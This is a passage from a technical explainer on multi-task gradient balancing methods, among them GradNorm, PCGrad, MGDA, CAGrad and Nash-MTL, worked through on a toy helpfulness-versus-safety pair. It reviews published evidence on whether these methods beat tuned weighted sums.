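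4. Take a gradient step on the loss weights to reduce $\sum_i |G_i - \bar{G}\, r_i^{\alpha}|$, treating the targets as constants so that the weights do not drift towards zero. The slope is 4 for $w_1$, whose gradient is too long, and −1.41 for $w_2$, whose gradient is too short. With a learning rate of 0.025, the loss weights become 0.900 and 1.035.
5. Rescale the loss weights so that they add up to the number of objectives. They become 0.930 and 1.070.

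In the same iteration, the network takes an ordinary training step on the weighted sum.

A single iteration barely changes the direction of training. If the gradients and loss ratios stayed the same, the loss weights would settle near 0.30 and 1.70. The combined direction would then be about $(-0.5, 1.7)$, which would make the model less helpful. With $\alpha = 0$, the weights would settle near 0.52 and 1.48, which gives the unit-length direction again, apart from scale. So balancing the rates can worsen an objective that is improving quickly, even when another step would improve both objectives.

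Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on photographs of rooms, with a network that predicted depth, object types and the orientation of surfaces. With equal weights, the error on surface orientation was 0.192, compared with 0.169 for a network trained on that task alone, which is negative transfer. GradNorm with $\alpha = 1.5$ reduced this error to 0.174 and also beat equal weights on the other two tasks. They then trained a new network with the loss weights fixed at their averages from the GradNorm run. Its error on surface orientation was 0.171, so most of the benefit on that task seems to come from finding good weights rather than from changing them during training.

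### Whether larger gradients mean more room to learn

Gradient imbalance would be harmless, or even useful, if the largest gradients came from the tasks on which the model could improve most. Wu and colleagues tested whether they do, using GRPO on three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They used two mixtures of tasks and sampled each task in a mixture with equal probability. The first combined programming, mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, financial questions, and Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. The second combined three mathematics datasets, of which basic arithmetic was the easiest.

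A batch gives only a noisy estimate of a gradient, and noise spread over so many weights can make the estimate much longer than the true gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in half and took the inner product of the two halves' gradients. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, this product equals the true gradient's squared length on average.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared length of the gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH, and for basic arithmetic it was up to 33 times that for the other mathematics tasks. The gradients were therefore up to about 3.9 and 5.7 times as long, so basic arithmetic was in effect training at up to 5.7 times the learning rate of the other mathematics tasks.

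Wu and colleagues measured learning gains at several points in training by comparing the average reward just before and just after each point. Longer gradients tended to go with larger gains within a task, but not across tasks. Programming had the longest gradients in its mixture but some of the smallest gains, and basic arithmetic gained the least of the three mathematics tasks in the second half of training.

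Sampling tasks more often when their gradients were longer reduced average accuracy in five of the six pairings of model and mixture. The strategy should help if a longer gradient means the model has more to learn from a task. The largest drop was from 69.7% to 66.0%, but some were under one percentage point, so the result is better evidence that the strategy has no benefit than that it does harm.

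Convex optimisation suggests why the pattern stops at the boundary between tasks. If $L^*$ is the lowest possible value of a loss $L$ with gradient $g$, then under standard assumptions

$$2\mu \leq \frac{|g|^2}{L - L^*} \leq 2\beta$$

where $\beta$ is an upper limit on the curvature and $\mu$ acts much like a lower limit. Within a task, the squared length therefore roughly tracks the remaining room for improvement. Another task can have quite different limits. For instance, the losses $x^2$ at $x = 1$ and $100x^2$ at $x = 0.1$ are both 1 above their minimum, but their gradients are 2 and 20.

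Wu and colleagues could not trace the imbalance to rewards, advantages, or the lengths of prompts and responses. It is therefore not explained by the fact that long responses produce smaller gradients in fine-tuning. They attribute the imbalance to inherent differences between tasks and did not test a correction. Their results are good evidence against letting gradient size decide how much each task counts, but they do not show whether making the gradients equal in size would work better.

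### Amplifying a noisy or satisfied objective

Rescaling all gradients to the same length can give too much weight to an objective that has almost nothing left to learn. If the safety loss is almost at its minimum and its gradient has length 0.01, rescaling the gradient to length 1 makes it count 100 times as much. Rescaling can also give too much weight to noise. Suppose an objective's true gradient has length 0.1 and the batch adds noise of length 1 in an unrelated direction. After rescaling, that objective has as much influence as any other, but nearly all of its contribution is noise.

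GradNorm's use of training rates partly answers this objection. If one loss has fallen to 5% of its starting value and another to 50%, then $\alpha = 1.5$ sets the target gradient length for the first at about 3% of that for the second. In an experiment on photographs of faces, GradNorm often cut the weight for locating facial landmarks to 0.01 or less without reducing accuracy.

But the same rule keeps raising the weight of an objective that is stuck. On the face data, the classifiers for glasses and head pose settled on the most common answer and stopped improving. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with GradNorm and suggest detecting such tasks and excluding them from the balancing. *RotoGrad* (2021), which sets the common length to suit the tasks that have converged least, also mentions noisy tasks that make no progress as a difficult case.

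Jiang and colleagues tried GradNorm on their mixture of reward and distillation. When the reward gradient is 3,400 times as long as the distillation gradient, making them equally long gives the reward a weight of about 0.03%, which they describe as nearly turning reinforcement learning off. That description is fair for plain gradient descent at an unchanged learning rate, because the whole update becomes more than a thousand times shorter. However, the two weighted gradients are equally long, so an optimiser that adjusts for the overall size of the update, as Adam largely does, would restore much of the reward's influence.

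Their results with GradNorm are mixed. In 500-step runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, reward collapsed at step 221 with equal weights and at step 358 with GradNorm. It also collapsed at step 412 with GRPO alone, so imbalance between the two signals cannot be the only cause. On a second set of word problems, GradNorm finished with the highest reward of any method, while the equal-weights run collapsed. On MATH, the GradNorm run collapsed.

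Jiang and colleagues propose rescaling the two signals at each token and reducing the teacher's influence where the signals conflict. Both versions that they ran for 500 steps on this model avoided collapse on all four datasets. However, they tuned one version separately for each dataset, and the other finished with a reward of only 0.28 on a set of science questions where GradNorm reached 0.79.

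Ramesh and colleagues give more weight to tasks with low reward or slow improvement, without using gradient lengths. Their method then samples prompts until each task has its intended share of the prompts that produce a gradient. On nine puzzle tasks, it raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 percentage points over standard GRPO, but average accuracy fell when the settings favoured the worst task more strongly. The method would still give weight to a task that the model cannot learn.

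The approach also relies on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct. Separately trained helpfulness and safety reward models may use different scales, so a low score from one may not be comparable to a low score from the other. GAPO, Li and colleagues' method for training on such scores, rescales the gradients instead.

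## Update rules that try to improve every objective at once

Rescaling two gradients to equal length gives a step that improves both objectives, but with three objectives the same rescaling can make one worse. Other rules search for a common descent direction, a direction $d$ with $g_i \cdot d$ positive for every objective $i$.

For the toy pair, $d = (a, b)$ is a common descent direction if $4a > 0$ and $b - a > 0$, which means $b > a > 0$. These directions fill a wedge 45° wide, between $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. For any two gradients at an angle $\phi$, the wedge in their plane is $180° - \phi$ wide. It narrows as the conflict gets stronger and vanishes when the cosine reaches −1.

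Every direction inside the toy pair's wedge is also a weighted sum in which safety has between 2 and 4 times the weight of helpfulness. The rules below are therefore different ways of choosing new weights at each step.

### PCGrad

Yu and colleagues proposed PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients) as a remedy for the tragic triad. One update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each objective, and make a working copy $\tilde g_i$ of each.
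2. For each objective $i$, go through the other objectives in random order. Whenever $\tilde g_i \cdot g_j$ is negative, remove the part of $\tilde g_i$ that opposes $g_j$:

$$\tilde g_i \leftarrow \tilde g_i - \frac{\tilde g_i \cdot g_j}{|g_j|^2}\, g_j$$

3. Add the working copies to get $d$.

Each projection leaves $\tilde g_i$ perpendicular to $g_j$. If no gradients conflict, the result is the plain sum.

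For the toy pair, $g_1 \cdot g_2 = -4$ and $|g_2|^2 = 2$, so the helpfulness gradient becomes $(4, 0) + 2(-1, 1) = (2, 2)$. Since $|g_1|^2 = 16$, the safety gradient becomes $(-1, 1) + 0.25(4, 0) = (0, 1)$. The update is their sum, $d = (2, 3)$, whose inner products with $g_1$ and $g_2$ are 8 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the helpfulness loss falls by about 0.08 and the safety loss by about 0.01.

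The gain on each objective has a simple form. The projected safety gradient is perpendicular to $g_1$, so it contributes nothing to helpfulness, and the same holds the other way round. For two conflicting gradients this leaves

$$g_i \cdot d = |g_i|^2 (1 - \cos^2\phi)$$

Training on objective $i$ alone would improve it by $|g_i|^2$. PCGrad therefore keeps the same fraction of that improvement for each objective, which is half for the toy pair. It doesn't reduce the imbalance between objectives, so helpfulness still improves 8 times as much as safety, as it would if each were trained alone.

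With three or more objectives, PCGrad can fail to find a common descent direction even when one exists. Take the gradients $(12, 0, 0)$, $(-1, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, -2, 2)$, which all conflict with each other. Removing the first gradient's component along the second gives $(6, 6, 0)$, and removing that result's component along the third gives $(4, 2, 4)$. This vector conflicts with the second gradient again, because the last projection added back a component that opposes it. When PCGrad projects the first gradient in this order, the full update makes objective 2 worse, regardless of the order used for the other two gradients.

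Random ordering at least stops the same objective from always coming last, and Yu and colleagues found that it clearly beat a fixed order on a set of 50 robot tasks. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) removes the need for an order. Its rule, UPGrad, moves each gradient to the nearest direction that opposes none of the objectives, then averages the results. With two objectives, this matches PCGrad apart from scale. With three or more, it requires solving a small optimisation problem for each objective at every step.

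#### Where PCGrad converges

Yu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for two convex losses, meaning bowl-shaped losses without separate local minima. If the learning rate is at most $1/L$, where $L$ is the same upper bound as in their theorem on single steps, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. The proof shows that a step taken under conflict lowers the total loss by at least

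$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,(1 - \cos^2\phi)\,|g_1 + g_2|^2$$

This is zero in only two cases. Either $g_1 + g_2 = 0$, so the total loss is at its minimum, or the cosine is −1, so each projection removes the whole gradient and training stops at whatever point it has reached.

The one-weight model, with a helpfulness loss of $(x-1)^2$ and a safety loss of $x^2$, shows how poor that point can be. From $x = 3$, both gradients are positive and PCGrad takes ordinary steps. Once $x$ drops below 1, the gradients have opposite signs, which in one dimension means a cosine of −1, so training stops. With small steps, the total loss is close to 1 when this happens, twice the minimum of 0.5 at $x = 0.5$. A run that starts at $x = -2$ stops just above 0 instead. Both end points are Pareto optimal, but the starting weight determines which of the two losses ends up near zero.

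Yu and colleagues correctly reply that noise in gradients from small batches of data makes a cosine of exactly −1 unlikely, and real models have far more than one weight. But if the underlying gradients are opposed, projection removes most of the signal along with the conflict, leaving an update that is mostly noise. In their theorem for non-convex losses, the guaranteed rate of convergence also gets worse as the cosine approaches −1, though they did not see this slowdown in their own learning curves.

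#### Results from 2020

PCGrad became well known for its results on Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one policy on 10 tasks and another on 50. With PCGrad, the policies learned all 10 tasks and about 70% of the 50. With ordinary joint training, they learned fewer than half of the tasks in each set. Separate policies for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

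They also tested PCGrad's changes to the update's direction and length separately. Using PCGrad's direction with the original length did worse than the full method. Using only its length did much worse, about as badly as GradNorm. So the change of direction accounted for most of the benefit on these tasks.

When Liu and colleagues tested PCGrad on the same two sets in 2021, its success rates were lower than in the earlier results, at 72% and 50%. Ordinary joint training reached 49% and 36%. They trained for 2 million steps, and the shorter training may explain much of the drop on the larger set. PCGrad still did much better than joint training in both experiments.

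On photographs of rooms, PCGrad's benefit seems to have had a different source. Training losses fell about as fast with PCGrad as without it, but the loss on new images ended lower for two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that PCGrad acted as a form of regularisation in this case, as weight decay does. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that PCGrad helps by freeing a stalled optimiser, at least for supervised learning.

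### Multiple-gradient descent

Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, considers every weighted average of the gradients and takes the shortest:

$$d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i, \qquad \alpha \text{ minimises } \Bigl|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Bigr|^2 \text{ with } \alpha_i \geq 0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The set of all these averages is the convex hull of the gradients. For two gradients, it is the line segment between their tips, and $d$ is the point on that segment closest to zero.

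The shortest average $d$ satisfies $g_i \cdot d \geq |d|^2$ for every objective, however many there are. If $g_i \cdot d$ were smaller than $|d|^2$ for some objective, moving a little way from $d$ towards $g_i$ would give a shorter average, which is impossible because $d$ is already the shortest. Every objective therefore improves unless $d$ is zero, in which case the point is Pareto stationary.

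#### The formula for two objectives

With two objectives, write the average as $g_2 + \alpha(g_1 - g_2)$. The derivative of its squared length with respect to $\alpha$ is

$$2\,(g_1 - g_2) \cdot \bigl(g_2 + \alpha(g_1 - g_2)\bigr)$$

Setting this to zero gives

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1) \cdot g_2}{|g_1 - g_2|^2}$$

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the closest point of the segment is one of its ends, so $\alpha$ becomes 0 or 1.

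For the toy pair, $g_2 - g_1 = (-5, 1)$, so $\alpha = 6/26 \approx 0.23$. The update $d$ is $0.23(4, 0) + 0.77(-1, 1)$, or about $(0.15, 0.77)$. Its inner product with each gradient is about 0.62. The two inner products are equal because $d$ is perpendicular to $g_1 - g_2$ whenever $\alpha$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, each loss falls by about 0.006.

When the gradients agree, the shortest vector can lie at an end of the segment. If the safety gradient were $(1, 1)$, the formula would give $\alpha = -0.2$, so MGDA would set $\alpha$ to 0 and follow the safety gradient alone. Helpfulness would still improve, because $(4, 0) \cdot (1, 1) = 4$. In general, MGDA gives the longer gradient no weight whenever the cosine of the angle between the gradients is at least the ratio of the shorter length to the longer one.

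Sener and Koltun brought MGDA to deep networks with a solver for any number of objectives. The solver starts with equal weights, finds the objective on which the current weighted average of the gradients makes the least progress, and shifts weight towards it by the amount the two-gradient formula gives. It repeats this until the weights stop changing. It uses only the inner products between gradients, so it is fast even for a network with millions of parameters.

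Most of the computation goes into finding the gradients, because each objective needs its own backward pass, which works back through the network to find the gradient. Sener and Koltun reduced this to a single backward pass for networks in which one shared part feeds a separate output part for each task. They use gradients with respect to the shared part's output instead of its weights.

#### Why the smaller gradient dominates

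The point on the segment closest to zero usually lies near the tip of the shorter gradient. In the toy pair, safety has the shorter gradient and gets 77% of the weight. Equal progress also means no objective can improve faster than the one with the least to gain. The update $d$ is never longer than the shortest gradient, so, as Quinton and Rey point out, it shrinks towards zero when any one gradient does.

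Suppose the developer divides the safety loss by 100. The safety gradient becomes $(-0.01, 0.01)$, and MGDA's progress on helpfulness drops from 0.62 to about 0.0001. Under PCGrad it would stay at 8. A short gradient can therefore limit progress on the other objectives under MGDA, whereas PCGrad has the opposite bias and lets a long gradient dominate the update.

This is awkward for training on helpfulness and safety. Li and colleagues note that a gradient may be small because its objective has already converged, in which case MGDA concentrates on the objective that needs the least improvement. GAPO addresses this by rescaling the gradients before applying MGDA. If two gradients both have length 1, the point closest to the origin on the segment between them is the midpoint, so the result is again the sum of the unit-length gradients, apart from scale.

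Liu and colleagues found signs of this bias on real tasks. On photographs of rooms, MGDA cut the average error in surface orientation from 28.2° to 24.9°, about the same as for a network trained on that task alone, but the score for labelling objects fell from 39.3 to 30.5. They also trained an image classifier on 2,000 labelled pictures with the help of two secondary tasks. Accuracy was 81% with a weighted sum and 61% with MGDA, a gap they attribute to MGDA neglecting the main task.

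#### Why it stops at any Pareto stationary point

MGDA stops at a Pareto stationary point because the shortest average is zero there. In the one-weight model, the helpfulness gradient at $x = 3$ is 4 and the safety gradient is 6. MGDA follows the smaller gradient to $x = 1$, where the helpfulness loss is 0, the safety loss is 1, and the shortest average is zero. From $x = -2$, MGDA follows the safety gradient to $x = 0$.

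The length of MGDA's vector is also the standard measure of how far a point is from being Pareto stationary. Hu and colleagues proved that the smallest length reached in $T$ steps falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. This is the best rate possible in general, but the theorem does not determine which Pareto stationary point the model reaches.

### CAGrad

Liu and colleagues designed CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) to improve the worst-off objective without losing sight of the average loss. Let $g_0$ be the average of the gradients. CAGrad searches a ball around $g_0$ for the update with the largest minimum progress:

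$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad |d - g_0| \leq c\,|g_0|$$

The developer chooses $c$, which sets the radius of the ball.

Searching over every weight of a large network would be hopeless, but the problem reduces to a search over one number per objective. The worst progress of $d$ equals the smallest value of $g_w \cdot d$ over all weighted averages $g_w$ of the gradients. For a given $g_w$, the best $d$ goes from $g_0$ to the edge of the ball in the direction of $g_w$. One update therefore goes as follows:

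1. Compute each gradient and their average $g_0$.
2. Find the weighted average $g_w$ that minimises $g_w \cdot g_0 + c\,|g_0|\,|g_w|$.
3. Set $d = g_0 + c\,|g_0|\, g_w / |g_w|$.

For the toy pair, $g_0 = (1.5, 0.5)$ has length 1.58, so with $c = 0.5$ the ball has radius 0.79. Safety is the worst-off objective throughout the relevant part of the ball, so the minimum in step 2 puts all the weight on safety and $g_w = g_2$. CAGrad then moves 0.79 from $g_0$ in the direction of the safety gradient, to about $(0.94, 1.06)$. The inner products are 3.76 for helpfulness and 0.12 for safety, so both objectives improve, though safety barely does.

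#### What $c$ controls

With $c = 0$, the ball shrinks to a point and CAGrad is gradient descent on the average loss. For the toy pair, the step still makes the model less safe for any $c$ below about 0.45, because the ball is too small to contain a direction that improves both objectives. At $c = 0.9$, the progress is about 1.98 on helpfulness and 1.01 on safety. As $c$ grows without limit, $g_0$ has less influence on the direction, which approaches MGDA's.

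When $c \ge 1$, the ball contains the zero vector, which leaves every objective unchanged. The best worst-case progress therefore cannot be negative, so CAGrad never harms an objective to first order. When $c < 1$, the ball excludes zero, and CAGrad has to move even if every available move harms some objective.

That obligation to move is the reason CAGrad can converge to an optimum of the average loss. Let $L_0$ be the average loss and $H$ an upper bound on how fast its gradient can change. With a learning rate $\eta$ of at most $1/H$, one step changes $L_0$ by at most

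$$-\eta\, g_0 \cdot d + \frac{\eta}{2}|d|^2 = -\frac{\eta}{2}\bigl(|g_0|^2 - |d - g_0|^2\bigr) \leq -\frac{\eta}{2}(1 - c^2)\,|g_0|^2$$

The last step relies on $d$ staying inside the ball. If $c$ is below 1, the average loss keeps falling until $g_0$ approaches zero. For convex losses that means the minimum, but for a neural network it may only be a point where the average loss is flat. The guaranteed fall per step is proportional to $1 - c^2$, so a larger ball reduces it. At $c = 0.9$, it is only 19% of its value at $c = 0$.

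In the one-weight model, CAGrad with $c = 0.5$ continues past $x = 1$. Between 0.5 and 1, moving left harms helpfulness, and the least harmful update in the ball is $0.5\,g_0$. Training therefore proceeds at half speed and settles at $x = 0.5$, the minimum of the average loss.

No rule can provide this guarantee and also avoid ever harming an objective. At a Pareto stationary point that does not minimise the average loss, such as $x = 0.9$, lowering the average to first order requires making one objective worse. A developer who wants a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety therefore has to accept steps that lower one of them. For a developer who wants to avoid losing any safety, stopping at such a point may be better.

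#### How CAGrad performed

On the set of 10 robot tasks, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 83% for CAGrad and 72% for PCGrad. On the set of 50, the rates were 52% and 50%, a difference within the variation between runs. Separate policies for each task reached 90% on the first set and 74% on the second, so a good deal of negative transfer remained. Liu and colleagues tried three values of CAGrad's $c$ on each set and kept the best, whereas PCGrad has no such setting.

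On the photographs of rooms, ordinary joint training with equal weights was on average 5.6% worse than separate networks. PCGrad reduced the gap to 4.0%, MGDA to 1.4% and CAGrad to 0.2%. The CAGrad result used $c = 0.4$, which gave the lowest average training loss, but $c = 0.8$ did better on test images, beating separate networks by 2.3%.

A CAGrad step on the 50 robot tasks took 27.8 seconds, compared with 59.8 for PCGrad, which makes its projections one after another. A faster version of CAGrad computes separate gradients for only 8 randomly chosen tasks and treats the rest as one group. It took 11.4 seconds and lowered the success rate from 52% to 50%.

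### Nash-MTL and FAMO

Later rules mostly try to remove the dependence on gradient length or the cost of computing every gradient. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat the objectives as parties to a negotiation, each with a payoff of $g_i \cdot d$. Their rule, Nash-MTL, picks the direction that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs. Multiplying a loss by 100 only adds a constant to that sum, so it leaves the direction unchanged. The solution is $d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$ with positive weights that satisfy

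$$\alpha_i\,(g_i \cdot d) = 1 \quad \text{for every } i$$

With two objectives, subtracting one equation from the other gives $\alpha_1 |g_1| = \alpha_2 |g_2|$, so the Nash-MTL update points in the same direction as the sum of the unit-length gradients. The two directions can differ only with three or more objectives, where Nash-MTL keeps every payoff positive and the unit-length sum does not always do so.

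The largest gains came where the losses had very different scales. On 11 properties of molecules, weighting the losses equally gave results on average 178% worse than training separate models. PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad were between 113% and 126% worse, and Nash-MTL, the best joint model, was 62% worse. A simple baseline that is also unaffected by the scale of the losses was 78% worse, so much of the improvement probably came from correcting the scales.

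At every step, Nash-MTL needs a backward pass for each objective and then has to solve approximately for the objectives' weights. Navon and colleagues sped up training by up to 10 times by updating these weights only once every few steps, though performance sometimes dropped noticeably. Using gradients with respect to a shared layer's output, as Sener and Koltun do, made Nash-MTL much worse.

FAMO (fast adaptive multitask optimization; Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) does not compute a separate gradient for each objective, so it needs only one backward pass however many objectives there are. It is designed to reduce every loss by the same percentage, which is equivalent to applying MGDA to the logarithms of the losses. It takes one step on a weighted sum of the losses, measures how far each loss fell, and shifts weight towards those that fell least, rather than solving for the weights. It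 ran 25 times as fast as Nash-MTL on a problem with two parameters.

This saving makes FAMO less precise. It adjusts its weights based on the previous step and approaches the right balance only gradually, so it cannot guarantee that any single step improves every objective. Percentage decreases in loss also make sense only if the losses are positive, so a loss that can go below zero has to be shifted first. The choice of shift affects how much each objective counts.

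### The rules on the example pair

The guarantees above apply to the vector $d$. In practice, an optimiser such as Adam usually turns $d$ into the step, which can undo the choice of direction. On the first step of a run, Adam keeps little more than the sign of each entry of $d$. The updates $(3, 1)$, $(2, 3)$ and $(0.15, 0.77)$ would all become $(1, 1)$, which improves helpfulness and leaves safety unchanged. Later steps depend on Adam's running averages, so the rules do lead to different training runs, but even when $d$ is a common descent direction, the step Adam takes may not be.

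The table compares the rules before any such adjustment. Progress on objective $i$ is $g_i \cdot d$. The updates differ a lot in length, so the fifth column uses updates rescaled to length 1. The last column gives the safety weight, relative to a helpfulness weight of 1, for which an ordinary weighted sum points in the same direction as the update.

| Rule | Update $d$ | Progress on helpfulness | Progress on safety | Progress at length 1 (helpfulness, safety) | Equivalent safety weight |
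|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | 12 | −2 | 3.79, −0.63 | 1 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.94, 1.06) | 3.76 | 0.12 | 2.66, 0.08 | 2.12 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 8 | 1 | 2.22, 0.28 | 2.40 |
| Unit-length sum | (0.29, 0.71) | 1.17 | 0.41 | 1.53, 0.54 | 2.83 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.78, 0.78 | 3.33 |

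## Whether a tuned weighted sum does as well

The case for PCGrad and the other special update rules has four premises:

1. The gradients of different objectives often conflict during joint training.
2. This conflict leaves the finished model worse than it had to be.
3. The special rules prevent that harm.
4. No fixed weights in an ordinary weighted sum would prevent it as well.

The second premise is doubtful because measured conflict predicts negative transfer poorly. The fourth is also doubtful, because each special rule is just a way of choosing new weights at each step. If a rule's equivalent weights stayed the same throughout training, a developer could fix them at the start and get the same run, apart from the size of the steps. So a special rule can beat the best fixed weights only if its weights change in a useful way during training.

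### Two studies from 2022

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They kept the models small, at 120 million parameters, so that the two tasks would interfere more. They varied the task weights by changing the share of French examples, and trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine shares from 10% to 90% and six learning rates. They then trained models with PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and two other methods, using the same batch size and number of steps and tuning the learning rate for each method.

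All of the special methods fell on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums. In most runs, the methods' equivalent weights barely changed during training, which explains why fixed weights could match them.

The special methods did worse when Romanian replaced Chinese. Romanian had only 0.6 million training examples, against 41 million for French. A weighted sum with a split of about 30 to 70 did best on both languages in testing. The special methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse, even though their training losses were still on the curve.

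Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues instead used the same time to train a model with four times as many layers on a weighted sum. It trained slightly faster than the small model with MGDA and beat the small models' whole trade-off curve.

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) made the stronger claim that a plain sum, with every weight left at 1, does as well as methods such as PCGrad and MGDA when combined with ordinary regularisation, such as weight decay and early stopping. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to classify, the plain sum reached 90.90% accuracy, PCGrad 90.93% and MGDA 90.22%. The highest score, 90.99%, came from a method that draws its weights at random at every step. PCGrad took about 35 times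 as long as the plain sum per pass through the data.

Kurin and colleagues also repeated the robot-arm experiments that had made PCGrad well known. They rescaled the rewards for each task, stored more past experience and added weight decay. With these changes, no special rule significantly beat the plain sum on either 10 or 50 tasks. They think the plain sum did badly in the 2020 experiments because the rewards were not rescaled. Their own results varied a lot between runs, so PCGrad could still have a modest advantage on the 50 tasks.

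Their explanation is that the special rules act partly as regularisation. Without regularisation on CelebA, the plain sum quickly drove the training losses towards their minimum and then overfitted. The special rules overfitted later, much as the plain sum did with weight decay. MGDA and PCGrad can stop before the total loss reaches its minimum, which may reduce overfitting. The noise from PCGrad's random ordering may also reduce it.

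Kurin and colleagues also tested GradDrop, a method that randomly removes gradient entries depending on how much their signs differ between tasks. A version that ignored the signs did about as well, which is evidence that GradDrop doesn't work by reducing conflict. They suggest regularisation as only a partial explanation for why it works.

The two studies disagree about whether the weights need tuning. On photographs of streets, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Kurin and colleagues still found equal weights competitive. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models gave labelling a weight below 0.2, and that well-chosen weights beat every special method they tried. The studies used different procedures for choosing models, so it is hard to tell which conclusion holds more widely.

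### What a fair comparison requires

Xin and colleagues collected published results on CelebA and found that the reported error for the same method varied widely between papers. The average error ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for a weighted sum, and from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA. When they tested the methods themselves, the errors were much closer together, at 9.23% for a weighted sum, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA. Many of the published figures resembled scores on validation data, which is used to choose settings. The weighted sum's error on that data was only 8.73%.

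Another problem is that many researchers try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated such searches with different starting learning rates and found that the best result varied six to seven times as much across these searches as across repeated runs at one learning rate. When learning rates are spaced this widely, repeating each method with different random seeds therefore does not show that an improvement is real.

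The ranking can also depend on how the evaluation weights the tasks. With 90% of the weight on French, MGDA beat PCGrad and GradNorm, but with equal weights it lost to both. The ranking changed because the methods had reached different points on the same trade-off curve between tasks.

A fair test should therefore compare a special rule with a whole curve of weighted sums. It should tune the learning rate and regularisation equally carefully for each method, choose settings on validation data and report results on separate test data. It should also count computing time for both tuning and the final runs. The special rule is better if it finds a model that beats the curve on every objective, or if it reaches a good point on the curve in less total computing time. For rules that change the weights, it is also useful to train again with the weights fixed at their average.

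### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

A model that minimises a weighted sum with positive weights is always Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a lower sum. If the losses are convex, the reverse also holds: every Pareto optimal point minimises some weighted sum, though one of the weights may have to be zero. In the one-weight model, a weight of $w$ on safety gives the total

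$$(x-1)^2 + w x^2$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/(1+w)$. Raising $w$ from zero moves $x$ from 1 towards 0, through all the possible compromises.

Neural network losses are not convex, so a weighted sum may miss some compromises. Suppose we add a model E, which scores 82 on helpfulness and 55 on safety, to models A, B and D from the earlier table. E is Pareto optimal, and it is the best choice for a developer who wants the safest model with a helpfulness score of at least 80. But E's weighted total is lower than A's (90 and 40) when the safety weight is below 0.53, and lower than B's (75 and 80) when the weight is above 0.28. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so a weighted sum never selects E.

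Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, suggest choosing between models at random. Sending half of all requests to A and half to B gives average scores of 82.5 and 60, which beats E on both objectives. Varying the split can produce any average on the straight line between two models' scores, so the trade-off curve no longer has inward dips containing solutions that a weighted sum would miss.

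Language models sample their responses, so their policies are already random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that weighted sums can find every Pareto optimal policy if policies may be random, but may miss some if policies must be deterministic. The claim about random policies assumes that every such policy is available, whereas a real network may be unable to represent some mixtures. Training on a weighted sum also may not settle on a particular mixture. At a safety weight of 0.375, A, B and every mixture of them have the same total, so training could end at any of them.

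Hu and colleagues also worked out when weighted sums miss part of the curve for a linear network that shares one hidden layer between several prediction tasks. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit all of them as well as any linear model could, and any positive weights achieve this. With fewer units, fitting one task better can mean fitting another worse.

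With a single unit, and under some technical assumptions, weighted sums reach the whole curve only if one can flip the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. Flipping is allowed because each task has its own output layer, which can reverse the sign. Two tasks always meet this condition. Three tasks whose ideal predictions are all negatively correlated with each other never do, because each flip reverses the signs of two of the three correlations, which always leaves at least one negative.

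Hu and colleagues tested this by training a network on three tasks that involved predicting forces in a robot, using 100,000 random weightings. Most of the resulting models were good at only one or two tasks, while MGDA found a balanced compromise that none of the weightings reached. So the fourth premise can be true. But the network had only one hidden unit, and Hu and colleagues say they do not dispute the experimental results of Xin and colleagues. Their result also gives no reason to expect a weighted sum to miss compromises when helpfulness and safety are the only objectives.

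### The cost of searching and weights that change

Even if good fixed weights exist, finding them can take many training runs. Varying the weights in steps of 10% gives 9 combinations for two objectives, 36 for three and 126 for five. Trying six learning rates with each combination would take 756 runs for five objectives. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their grid search takes too much compute for general use, and *AutoScale* (2025), which proposes finding the weights within a single run, calls this problem a major open challenge.

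A special rule that reliably found a good compromise in one run would therefore be useful even if it never beat the best weighted sum. But on the 50 robot tasks, one PCGrad run took nine days and one run with the plain sum took 15 hours, so a developer could try about 14 weightings in the time of one PCGrad run. A special rule can also settle on a poor compromise, as one did in the Romanian experiment.

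The other main reply is that the best weights may change during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, point out that some objectives are much quicker to learn than others. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. One of their methods raises the weight of objective $i$ according to

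$$I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k$$

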